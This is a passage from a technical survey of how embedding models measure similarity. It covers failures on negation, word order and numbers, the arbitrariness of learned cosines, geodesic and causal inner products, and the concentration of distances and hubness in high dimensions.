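Negation may not be the hardest change for models to detect. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) altered English sentences in one respect at a time, for example from "The doctor believes the treatment works" to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". A model passes if it places a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. Across more than 275 languages and a range of models with fewer than 600 million parameters, negation was the easiest of four edits. The models did worse when the edit swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its antonym, or replaced it with a broader term (*penguin* with *bird*). No model was perfect, although the test is easier than Frias's natural comparison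 because the altered sentence competes with a faithful translation rather than a loose paraphrase.

Accuracy was also 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although each paragraph had only one altered sentence. A model that averages the vectors of all its tokens, as Gemini Embedding 2 does, would be expected to show this drop, because one altered token changes an average of a hundred vectors less than an average of ten.

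Models that place sounds and their descriptions in the same space have a similar problem. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) measures how close other texts are to a negated query, such as a request for a street without barking dogs, on a scale where an unrelated text scores 0 and a paraphrase scores 1. The same text without the negation scored 1.07 on average for five versions of the LAION-CLAP model and 1.05 for another model, WAVE-7B, so it was at least as close to the query as the paraphrase was. On average, the negated queries were also slightly closer to recordings that contained the unwanted sound than to the correct ones.

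One remedy is to compare the texts before reducing each to a single vector. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) tests 20 search models on several types of negation. Models that embed the query and the document separately mostly did poorly, while nearly all cross-encoders, which read both texts together and output a score, did well. Sentence-T5 embeds texts separately but still handled negation. It was trained for semantic similarity, so the training matters as well as the design. Another remedy is to train on sentences that focus on negation, since only the contradiction pushed hard in the InfoNCE example. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) takes a model already trained on a billion sentence pairs and continues its contrastive training on triples of sentences that focus on negation and hedging.

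### Who did what, and how much

A plain average of word vectors ignores word order. As *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) notes, any reordering of the same words has an identical vector, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a cosine of exactly 1. Current models avoid this because each word's vector depends on the words around it, but the resulting difference can be small. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) reports that in four general language models, including BERT and Llama 2, sentence structure affected similarity more than the roles of the participants did, while human judgements showed the opposite. The models even placed a sentence closer to one with the same structure but a different meaning than to one with the same structure and the same meaning, probably because the sentence with a different meaning repeated the original's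 words and the one with the same meaning used synonyms.

Models trained to produce embeddings do better, though unevenly. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested two large ones, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a 12-billion-parameter KaLM model. Each test item had a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that shared many words with the sentence but meant something else. A model succeeded if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Both models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person, place or thing. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as colour or size, or a relation, such as who acts on whom. The paper concludes that contrastive training tends to exploit the easiest available signal. The sentence about bananas in the worked example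 above offers such a signal, because its topic alone rules it out.

Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question in 54% of cases, while guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was at chance for four-digit whole numbers and reached 62% for numbers such as 0.8, on which the best model scored 74%. Reducing the questions to forms like "Which number is above 200?" generally improved accuracy. Full sentences that differed only by consecutive numbers had cosines close to 1, which suggests that the surrounding words determined most of the vector.

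However, closeness is poorly suited to this test. In the researchers' example, the question is about values above 200 and the possible answers are 220 and 180, which are equally far from 200. Even if a model arranged numbers perfectly in order, that order would not put the question nearer to 220. The poor scores therefore don't prove that the vectors lack numerical information, but they do show that the nearest answer often fails the stated condition, which is what matters to someone searching financial reports.

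### Frequent words

A word's frequency affects its distances in ways unrelated to its meaning. PMI exaggerates the association between rare words. In a table of a million counts, two words that occur once each, side by side, have a PMI of log 1,000,000 = 13.8. Two words that occur 10,000 times each, and 1,000 times together, have a PMI of only log 10 = 2.3, though the evidence for a connection is far stronger. In Hashimoto's basic walk, a word like *the* has to lie close to nearly every other word because it follows nearly all of them. The 2015 paper solves this by letting a hidden topic move through the space and giving each word a separate number for its frequency.

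The best-known measurement of the effect is in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022). It concerns BERT, a 2018 Google language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. The researchers used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, *carry* has different meanings in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". The researchers counted the meaning as the same if the word's two vectors had a cosine of at least 0.8, the cut-off that worked best on their training data. In the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, the experts found the same meaning in 54% of cases and the cosine rule in only 25%. Cosines fell with frequency even when the researchers accounted for how many senses each word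 has.

They attribute this to how much space a word's vectors occupy. For each of 39,621 words, they embedded ten uses and found the smallest ball that contained all ten vectors. The ball's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. If a frequent word's vectors are more spread out, two uses with the same meaning can easily be at a wide angle to each other. Correcting for frequency by adding it to a formula that predicted human ratings from cosine helped little, raising the explained variation from 44.3% to 44.6%. BERT had no contrastive training, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current embedding models.

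### Scoring a model against people

Researchers usually measure how well embeddings match human judgement with semantic textual similarity (STS) benchmarks. People rate how close in meaning pairs of sentences are, for example from 0 to 5, and the model provides a cosine for each pair. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the order of the two lists. With n pairs and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

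Suppose people rate four pairs 5, 4, 2 and 0.5, and the model's cosines are 0.91, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.86. Only the first two pairs are out of order, each by one rank, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8. Researchers often multiply this by 100.

This would be a respectable rank correlation, although the model gave a cosine of 0.86 to a pair that people consider almost unrelated. Rank correlation ignores the actual values, so a developer can't use it to choose a cosine cut-off. That matters because many models crowd their vectors into a few directions, which makes nearly all cosines high.

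A high score is also weak evidence of how well a model handles kinds of sentence that the benchmark lacks. *Magnitude Matters* (Parupudi, 2026) reports that the popular model all-mpnet-base-v2 had a rank correlation of 0.80 on the benchmark STS16 but only 0.26 on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, often in a different order, but don't always mean the same thing. PAWS has only yes-or-no labels, which limit the correlation and could explain part of the drop, but the same model scored 0.65 on pairs of questions from Quora, which also have yes-or-no labels. A larger model, bge-large-en-v1.5, did better on STS16 (0.86) but slightly worse on PAWS (0.24).

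### Replacing cosine

Such failures have led several researchers to propose other formulas for comparing two vectors. (A separate objection is that some models' cosines are partly arbitrary.) Parupudi proposes two that use the vectors' lengths. The first divides the dot product by the sum of the squared lengths minus the size of the dot product. The second doubles the dot product, divides it by the sum of the squared lengths and applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function. For vectors of length one and a positive cosine c, the formulas reduce to c ÷ (2 − c) and tanh(c). Both rise whenever the cosine rises, so they rank all such pairs exactly as cosine does. In Parupudi's results, the rank correlations are identical to four decimal places for three of the four models and barely differ for the fourth.

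The improvement is in the average squared error between the score and a label of 0 or 1. On PAWS, the second formula reduced this error from 0.51 to 0.33 for all-mpnet-base-v2. But tanh(1) is only 0.76, so the formula lowers every high score, which reduces the penalty for the many PAWS pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. Answering 0.5 for every pair would give a lower error, 0.25.

In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Ai (2026) proposes a measure called recos that can change the ranking. It divides the dot product by the largest value that reordering the vectors' coordinates could give, or by the most negative value if the dot product is negative. Two vectors score 1 if their coordinates rise and fall in the same order, even if they point in different directions. For (1, 5.5, 2, 4) and (1, 8.5, 2, 4), cosine is 0.98 and recos is 1. But the order of the coordinates depends on the axes,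 which usually have no meaning of their own in an embedding. Rotating the whole space could therefore change recos, even though it would leave every distance and angle unchanged.

Ai tested the measure with 11 models on seven STS benchmarks. It beat cosine in 71 of the 77 combinations, tied in five and lost in one, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But on average it raised the score only from 65.83 to 66.12 on the 100-point scale, and the largest average gain for any model was 0.96 points. With cosine, the best of the 11 models averaged 81.4 and the worst 48.3. Choosing a different model can therefore change the score about a hundred times as much as replacing cosine does on average.

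## When learned distances are arbitrary

In many models, training doesn't determine a unique set of vectors, though replacing cosine with another formula assumes that it does. Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit the data, and those predictions may depend on the vectors only through certain dot products. Different sets of vectors can then give the same dot products, and so the same predictions, but different distances between items. The distances in such a model depend partly on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers from which training started.

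### Different vectors, same predictions

Systems that recommend films or products show this most clearly. Their data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A common type of model gives every user and every item a vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. With two axes, the prediction for user u and item v is

prediction = u₁ × v₁ + u₂ × v₂.

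Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, point out that such a model allows rescaling. If we multiply the second coordinate of every item by a number s and divide the second coordinate of every user by s, the second term becomes (u₂ ÷ s) × (s × v₂). This still equals u₂ × v₂, so no prediction changes. We can rescale every other axis in the same way, each with its own number.

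Take the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the users (3, 2) and (3, −2). The first user's predicted scores are 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1, and the second user's are 1 and 5. All three versions in the table give these four scores. (The last column adds up the squares of all the coordinates.)

| Version | Items | Users | Cosine of items | Cosine of users | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
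| Original | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (3, 2), (3, −2) | 0 | 0.38 | 30 |
| Items' second axis shrunk tenfold | (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) | (3, 20), (3, −20) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 820 |
| Smallest sum of squares | (1.73, 1.41), (1.73, −1.41) | (1.73, 1.41), (1.73, −1.41) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20 |

Shrinking the second axis moves the items from a right angle to almost the same direction, while the users go from mildly similar to nearly opposite. The cosine of the two items is (1 − s²) ÷ (1 + s²), so it can take any value between −1 and 1, depending on s. The dot product of the two items also changes, from 0 to 0.99. Only the dot products between users and items stay fixed.

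Rotating all the vectors together also preserves the predictions, and it leaves every length and angle unchanged. Rescaling can change the angles greatly. Steck and colleagues show that if a model has as many axes as items, one choice of scale makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Another makes the cosines between users the same as those in the raw data, so they reflect nothing the model has learned about which users are alike. Both choices predict the same score for any given user and item.

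### The penalty decides

Whether a model has this freedom depends on its regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that developers add so that the model doesn't simply memorise its data. Let X be the table of users and items, A the matrix that turns a user's row into a vector, and B the matrix of item vectors. The model approximates X by XABᵀ. Steck and colleagues compare two common training goals, in which λ sets the strength of the penalty:

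- error + λ × (sum of squares in ABᵀ)
- error + λ × (sum of squares in XA + sum of squares in B)

The first penalty depends on A and B only through their product, which rescaling doesn't change, so every rescaled version of the model gets the same score. The second penalises the user vectors (XA) and the item vectors (B) separately. In the example, the shrunken version has a sum of squares of 820, compared with 30 for the original. The smallest possible sum for these predictions is 20, and every arrangement that reaches it is a rotation of the third version. Rotation doesn't change cosines, so the second penalty fixes the cosine of the two items at 0.2.

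Developers have reasons to use the first penalty. It is equivalent to training with randomly deleted inputs, a widely used technique, and earlier experiments found that it predicts new data better than the second penalty does. A unique cosine is also not necessarily a good measure of similarity. The value 0.2 is only the one that makes a penalty smallest, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether the second penalty gives the best measure of semantic similarity.

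They illustrated the problem with simulated data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity. They assigned 1,000 items at random to five clusters, made some items much more popular than others, and had 20,000 simulated users choose items according to their preferences among the clusters. They then trained models with 50 numbers per item and plotted the cosines between all items as a grid. For the first penalty, they plotted three grids, each using a different moderate scaling of the same solution. These grids looked very different from one another, and the second penalty produced a different pattern again. They compared the grids by eye and did not score how well each one recovered the five clusters.

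The proofs cover only linear models like the one above. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, since developers often apply different penalties to different layers, but they didn't test any. One of their remedies is to compare users by their predicted scores instead of their vectors. In the example, the predicted scores are (5, 1) and (1, 5), and their cosine is 0.38 under every scaling. Another remedy is to train the model on cosine.

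### Training on the sphere

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, builds a reply on that second remedy. He accepts the rescaling result but attributes the problem to training a model on dot products and then measuring angles that the training never controlled. Rescaling each vector to length one afterwards doesn't help, because it leaves the angles unchanged. If the vectors must keep length one during training, he argues, the axes can no longer be rescaled freely, because doing so would push some vectors off the unit sphere (the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin). Contrastive training usually works with vectors of length one, so on this view most current text embeddings avoid the problem.

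The proof has a gap. Suppose a rescaling multiplies axis i by cᵢ and every item vector v keeps length one. Then for every item,

(c₁² − 1) × v₁² + (c₂² − 1) × v₂² + … = 0.

Stretching one axis can offset shrinking another, so an item can keep its length without having a zero on every rescaled axis, contrary to Bouhsine's conclusion. For example, the two items from before, scaled to length one, are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Multiplying the first axis by 1.407 and the second by 0.1407 leaves both vectors at length one but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.98. If the user vectors are scaled inversely, the predictions stay the same.

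A third item at (1, 0) would prevent this, because it keeps length one only if the first axis keeps its scale, which forces the second axis to keep its scale too. So the argument works if there are enough different items for the number of dimensions. Rotations and rescalings together can stretch the space along any set of perpendicular directions, and describing such a stretch in k dimensions takes k × (k + 1) ÷ 2 numbers. Each item that has to keep its length fixes at most one of these numbers. With 50 dimensions there are 1,275 of them, so the 1,000 items in the simulation by Steck and colleagues would leave some distances between items undetermined even on the sphere. With 3,072 dimensions there are about 4.7 million, far fewer than the billion sentence pairs on which some text models train. Bouhsine's conclusion is therefore probably right for large text models, despite the error in his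 proof.

Rescaling the coordinates preserves the dot product (also called the inner product) between a user and an item, because the user's coordinates are divided by the same factors that multiply the item's. Contrary to a caption in the same paper, it doesn't generally preserve the dot product between two items. For example, doubling the first coordinate and halving the second changes the dot product of the item vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to 4 − 0.25 = 3.75.

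Even when training completely determines the cosine similarity between two sentences, that number may not reflect how similar their meanings are. The contrastive models in the previous section had vectors of length one, but many still placed a sentence closer to its contradiction than to its paraphrase.

### Distance along a curve

Straight-line distance can be the wrong measure even when it isn't arbitrary. A road around a lake might follow a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre, except for a gap of 10 degrees. The two ends are 2 × sin 5° = 0.17 kilometres apart in a straight line, but 350 × π ÷ 180 = 6.11 kilometres apart by road, which is 35 times as far. Data can have this shape too. If real items occur only along the curve, the straight line between the ends crosses a region that contains none. Which distance is better depends on the items. If the items are photos of a lamp taken while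 turning it almost full circle, the first and last look alike, so the short distance is the useful one.

Curves also give a model more freedom than rescaling does. Many generative models have a decoder, a neural network that turns a short vector, called a latent vector, into an item such as a picture. Suppose one model stores each point on the road by its distance from the start, z. Another stores it as a number w, which its decoder converts to a distance of w + w². Three towns at 0, 2 and 6 kilometres have the following positions:

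| | First town | Second town | Third town | Gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model (z) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 and 4 |
| Second model (w) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 |

Both models produce exactly the same road. But in the first model, the second town is twice as far from the third town as it is from the first, while in the second model it is the same distance from both.

The solution is to measure each small step by how far it moves the decoder's output. In the second model, a small step dw moves the output by (1 + 2w) × dw. Adding up these steps gives 2 between the first two towns and 4 between the next two, as in the first model. With more dimensions, the calculation uses the Jacobian J, the table of rates at which each output number changes with each latent number. The squared length of a small step dz is then

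dzᵀ JᵀJ dz.

The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric because it pulls the measurement of length back from the data into the latent space. It measures length only over small steps. The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, found by adding up the lengths of the small steps along it. *Beyond Local Linearity*, a 2026 paper on image encoders, describes the pullback metric as a standard tool for studying generative models.

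### Distances that survive retraining

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in all models that describe the data equally well, but researchers often allow for exceptions. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as identifiable if it recovers the true underlying factors, even if it leaves their order and scale undetermined. That is enough to find the factors but not to measure distances, which depend on the scales.

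In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) asked which distances are identifiable in the stricter sense. In one of their examples, two training runs on gene activity data from brain cells produced similar clusters of cells but different distances between the clusters, so a biologist could not use those distances to tell which cell types are closely related.

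They prove that geodesic distances are identifiable if the decoders are smooth and meet four conditions:

- The latent space is bounded and includes its boundary.
- No two latent vectors produce the same output.
- Every small change in a latent vector changes the output.
- All the decoders being compared can produce the same set of outputs.

The proof matches each point in the first model's latent space to a point in the second's by decoding it with the first model and then inverting the second model's decoder. A path in one space and the matching path in the other decode to the same path through the data. Length is measured along that decoded path, so matching paths have the same length, including the shortest paths between points. Angles and volumes agree for the same reason.

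Euclidean distances between latent vectors are generally not guaranteed to be identifiable. Syrota and colleagues show that they can be identifiable only if the decoder's outputs form a flat surface, one that could be unrolled onto a plane without stretching, like a paper tube but unlike a globe. Some researchers impose this flatness. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation*, a 2025 paper on cell data, describes training a model so that straight lines in its latent space are meaningful.

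To test the theory, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test items in each. To see how much each distance changes with retraining, they divided its standard deviation across models by its mean. They did this for handwritten digits, using a two-dimensional model that satisfies all four conditions, and for photos of faces, using a 64-dimensional model in which two latent vectors might produce the same picture. Geodesic distances varied less than Euclidean ones in both cases, with t statistics of −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces. (The paper's null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less, so its p-values, both 1.00, mean only that the data don't contradict this.) The geodesic distances still varied somewhat, as expected when separately trained models don't match the data equally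 well.

Shortest-path distances are stable but take more computation than Euclidean distances, because the program has to search for a path between each pair of points instead of applying a single formula. A stable distance can also be useless. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 0 for identical points and 1 for all others, which is the same in every model but shows only whether two points are identical.

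A geodesic distance is only as meaningful as the measure of length used on the data. For pictures, this measure is often the difference between pixels. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, a 2026 paper on image generators, describes it as a poor match for human perception. For example, shifting a photo slightly to one side changes many pixels but hardly changes what it shows. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, and that choosing a measure openly is better than accepting one by accident.

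A text embedding model usually has no decoder for measuring distances. The 2025 paper *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* instead measures small steps by how much they change other outputs, such as the scores of a classifier attached to the model. With a classifier, the distances reflect whatever it distinguishes. The paper reports that the resulting representations are consistent across separately trained models.

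### Choosing an inner product for language models

The vectors in a language model that predicts the next word can be changed without affecting its predictions, much as in the recommender systems. Such a model computes a vector λ for the text so far and stores an output vector γ for every word. The probability of each word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that multiplying every γ by any invertible matrix M, and every λ by the inverse of M's transpose, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rescaling the axes is a special case. Adding the same vector to every γ also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts λ · γ by the same amount for every word.

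Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the general principle that if a quantity changes when a model is rewritten without changing its function, it is a property of the parameters and not of the model. Whether angles are arbitrary can therefore depend on the part of the network. Attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier words, takes dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. These dot products allow the same kind of rewriting, so the angle between two queries is arbitrary. The rewriting doesn't affect the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, so it gives no reason to distrust the angles between them.

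Multiplying the output vectors by any invertible matrix keeps parallel lines parallel. If the step from *king* to *queen* is parallel to the step from *man* to *woman* in one version of the vectors, it is parallel in all of them, but the angle between that step and the step from *king* to the French *roi* can change.

Park and colleagues propose to settle the angles with a rule about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since all four combinations exist (*king*, *queen*, *roi*, *reine*). A causal inner product is one under which the directions of separable concepts are at right angles. If the concepts are also uncorrelated across randomly chosen words of the vocabulary, one such product for the directions u and v is

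uᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how widely they spread in each direction. The inverse gives more weight to directions with little spread, and this cancels any rescaling. Suppose u = (1, 1), v = (1, −1) and the spread is equal in both directions, so that C⁻¹ has no effect and the product is 0. After a tenfold shrinking of the second axis, the vectors are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the variance on that axis is a hundredth of what it was, and its weight is 100. The product is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, as before, whereas the cosine has gone up to 0.98.

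In d dimensions, the rule leaves d numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues chose the simplest option without a principle to justify it.

They tested the causal product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, while related ones, such as different verb endings, were not. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product also did fairly well, though it linked word frequency to many unrelated concepts. In Google's Gemma-2B, the ordinary product didn't capture the relations between concepts, but the causal product did. This contrast fits the theory, since training doesn't guarantee that the ordinary product will work.

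Later results are less favourable. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether a variant of the causal inner product helps carry a concept's direction from one language to another. The baseline only rotated one language's vectors to match the other's. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the causal version did better than the baseline in 50.3% of cases. A control that stretched the vectors by the same amounts in random directions did better in 51.0%. The directions the theory picks out therefore made no measurable difference to this task.

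A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, questions what the right angles show. It applies the method to a later study by Park and other researchers, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 900 concepts. With the same code, *joy* and *sadness* also come out nearly at right angles, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Nearly right angles appear in other cases too, including categories filled with random objects and an untrained model whose output vectors are random numbers. One could argue that *joy* and *sadness* are separable, because some contexts make both words more likely, but that doesn't explain the other cases.

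Multiplying by the inverse covariance evens out the spread of the vectors, which pushes them towards right angles. Random directions are also almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. *When Language Representations Interact*, a 2026 study of multilingual models, treats values near zero under the causal inner product as a sign that concepts are approximately separable. Such values are weak evidence without a comparison with random directions, because concepts with no meaning would produce them too.

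## Why distances bunch together in many dimensions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, and random points are nearly the same distance apart, which is called concentration of distances. Two other effects can also weaken the link between distance and meaning, even before anyone projects the embeddings onto a map. A few items, called hubs, can become neighbours of a great many others, and embeddings can crowd into a few directions.

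### The spread of random distances

Suppose the coordinates of two points in m dimensions are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In each coordinate, the difference between the points is also Gaussian, with variance 2. The square of that difference has mean 2 and variance 8. The squared distance is the sum of m such squares, so its mean is 2m and its standard deviation is √(8m).

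A small change in a number changes its square root by about the change divided by twice the root. The distance itself therefore has a mean of about √(2m) and a standard deviation of about √(8m) ÷ (2√(2m)) = 1, and so

standard deviation ÷ mean ≈ 1 ÷ √(2m).

For 768 dimensions, this approximation gives 2.6%. It is rough in two dimensions, so we can use the exact values there. The mean distance is √π and the mean squared distance is 4, so the variance is 4 − π and the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √((4 − π) ÷ π), or 52%.

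| Dimensions | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.93 | 52% |
| 10 | 4.36 | 0.99 | 23% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.00 | 7.1% |
| 768 | 39.2 | 1.00 | 2.6% |
| 3,072 | 78.4 | 1.00 | 1.3% |

The absolute spread hardly changes, but the mean keeps growing. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the same pattern for any data in which the squared differences between coordinates are independent, identically distributed and have finite variance. A computer can still rank distances of 39.1 and 39.2, but a slight change in the query may reverse their order. (Nearly equal distances can also make t-SNE maps unstable.)

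### The theorem and its exceptions

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a more general result. They assume a fixed number of data points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a query drawn independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a data point. Suppose that for some positive number p,

variance of (Dᵖ ÷ mean of Dᵖ) → 0 as the number of dimensions grows.

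Then for any ε above zero, however small, the probability that

farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance

approaches 1. The Gaussian points meet the condition with p = 2, because the variance is 8m ÷ (2m)² = 2 ÷ m. The proof uses the fact that a quantity with mean 1 and a vanishing variance is almost certainly close to 1. Since the number of points is fixed, this holds for the nearest and the farthest point at once, so their ratio also approaches 1.

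Beyer and colleagues show that the condition can hold even when the coordinates aren't independent, such as when each depends partly on the one before. It can also hold when later coordinates vary less and less. In their simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point in one dimension was roughly ten million times as far from the query as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it was only about four times as far.

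The theorem does not always apply to data of low intrinsic dimension. If every coordinate is a copy of the first, all the points lie on a line, and adding coordinates multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest stays the same. In another simulation, points on a plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions behaved like ordinary two-dimensional data.

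Real data often have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than coordinates, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of text embeddings from 10,000 Wikipedia texts. Their method compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For evenly spread points in d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.02 for 35. For three large models with 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates per vector, the estimates ranged from 11 to 81, depending on the model and the instruction given with the text. In a Gaussian cloud, the spread of distances is about 21% of the mean distance with 11 dimensions and about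 8% with 81. Distances in these models therefore probably bunch together much less than you would expect from the number of coordinates, though they still do so to some extent.

Clusters can also preserve contrast, if they are far enough apart. Suppose a 768-dimensional collection consists of two standard Gaussian clouds. Two points in the same cloud are about √1,536 = 39.2 apart. If the centres of the clouds are 40 apart, points in different clouds are about √(1,536 + 1,600) = 56 apart, which is easy to distinguish from 39.2. If the centres are only 5 apart, points in different clouds are about √(1,536 + 25) = 39.5 apart, and the difference of 0.3 is small compared with the distances' spread of about 1. Distances within each cloud still bunch together, so the nearest member of a cluster is hardly nearer than the rest. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend returning the whole cluster in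 such cases.

In search, the assumption most likely to fail is that the query is independent of the data, since people usually look for things that a collection contains. Suppose the query is a copy of a stored 768-dimensional item with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate. The query is then about 0.5 × √768 = 13.9 from that item and about 41.6 from every other item. Concentration helps here, because it makes an unrelated item unlikely to be nearly as close as the match. The theorem matters more when a query has no good match but the system still returns the nearest item.

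### How hubs form

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, count how many other items have a given item among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, because every item has exactly k nearest neighbours. A hub is an item with a much higher count. They summarise a collection by the skewness of its counts, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive if a few counts are very high. In the earlier example of *fruit* and its neighbours, the counts were 5, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a skewness of 1.6.

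For 10,000 random Gaussian points and k = 5, the skewness was 0.1 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. In 100 dimensions, some points were among the five nearest neighbours of several hundred others.

Radovanović and colleagues found that the hubs were the points closest to the mean of the data. The reason is visible in the formula for the squared distance between two points at distances r and s from the mean:

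squared distance = r² + s² − 2rs × cosine of the angle between them.

In three dimensions the angle varies widely, so a point's nearest neighbours are mostly those in the same direction from the mean. In 100 dimensions nearly all angles are close to 90 degrees, so the last term varies much less relative to the others and r has more influence.

A typical point in 100 dimensions is about 10 from the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Two typical points are about √(100 + 100) = 14.1 apart. A point two standard deviations closer to the mean, at 8.6, is about √(100 + 74) = 13.2 from a typical point. To be among the five nearest of 10,000 points to a typical point, a point has to be within about 11.3 of it. That requires a cosine between the two of at least 0.36 for another typical point but only 0.27 for the inner point, so the inner point is about 30 times as likely to be that close.

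For Gaussian data, Radovanović and colleagues prove that the inner point's average advantage grows with the number of dimensions once that number is large enough. Real data usually form clusters, and in most of the 50 data sets they examined, hubs were close to the centre of their own cluster rather than to the overall mean. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. Gaussian data centred on zero produced no hubs when points were compared by cosine, because cosine ignores how far a point is from the centre.

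### What hubs do to search

A hub appears in the results of many unrelated queries, and because each list has a fixed length, it displaces other items. *HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 6,980 queries each retrieved ten results from 100,000 passages. In one setup, which represented each passage by the vector of a single special token, 97.45% of the passages never appeared. At least 30% would have been missing even without hubs, because the queries returned only 69,800 results in total. But those results came from only about 2,550 passages, which appeared an average of 27 times each.

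Other current encoders show milder effects. *GICDM* (2026) measured hubs in several image encoders and found the fewest with DINOv2 on the ImageNet photo collection. Even there, the top 1% of images appeared among other images' five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as average, and 10% never appeared. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and less than 1% of images would never appear.

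One family of corrections centres the data, and another rescales the similarities. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes rescaling as the more effective of the two when the query and the results are of different kinds, such as text and images. *MINER* (2026), a paper on finding images of rare objects, uses a common version called CSLS:

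corrected score = 2 × similarity − query's average similarity to its k nearest images − image's average similarity to its k nearest queries.

Suppose a hub image has a similarity of 0.60 to a query, and the right image has 0.55. The hub's average similarity to its nearest queries is 0.58, while the right image's is 0.40. The correction doubles each image's similarity to the query and subtracts that average. It also includes a term for the query, which can be left out here because it is the same for both images. The hub then scores 1.20 − 0.58 = 0.62, and the right image scores 1.10 − 0.40 = 0.70. The correction needs a set of queries to compare each image with. *MINER* takes them from the test set, whereas a live search engine would have to use past queries.

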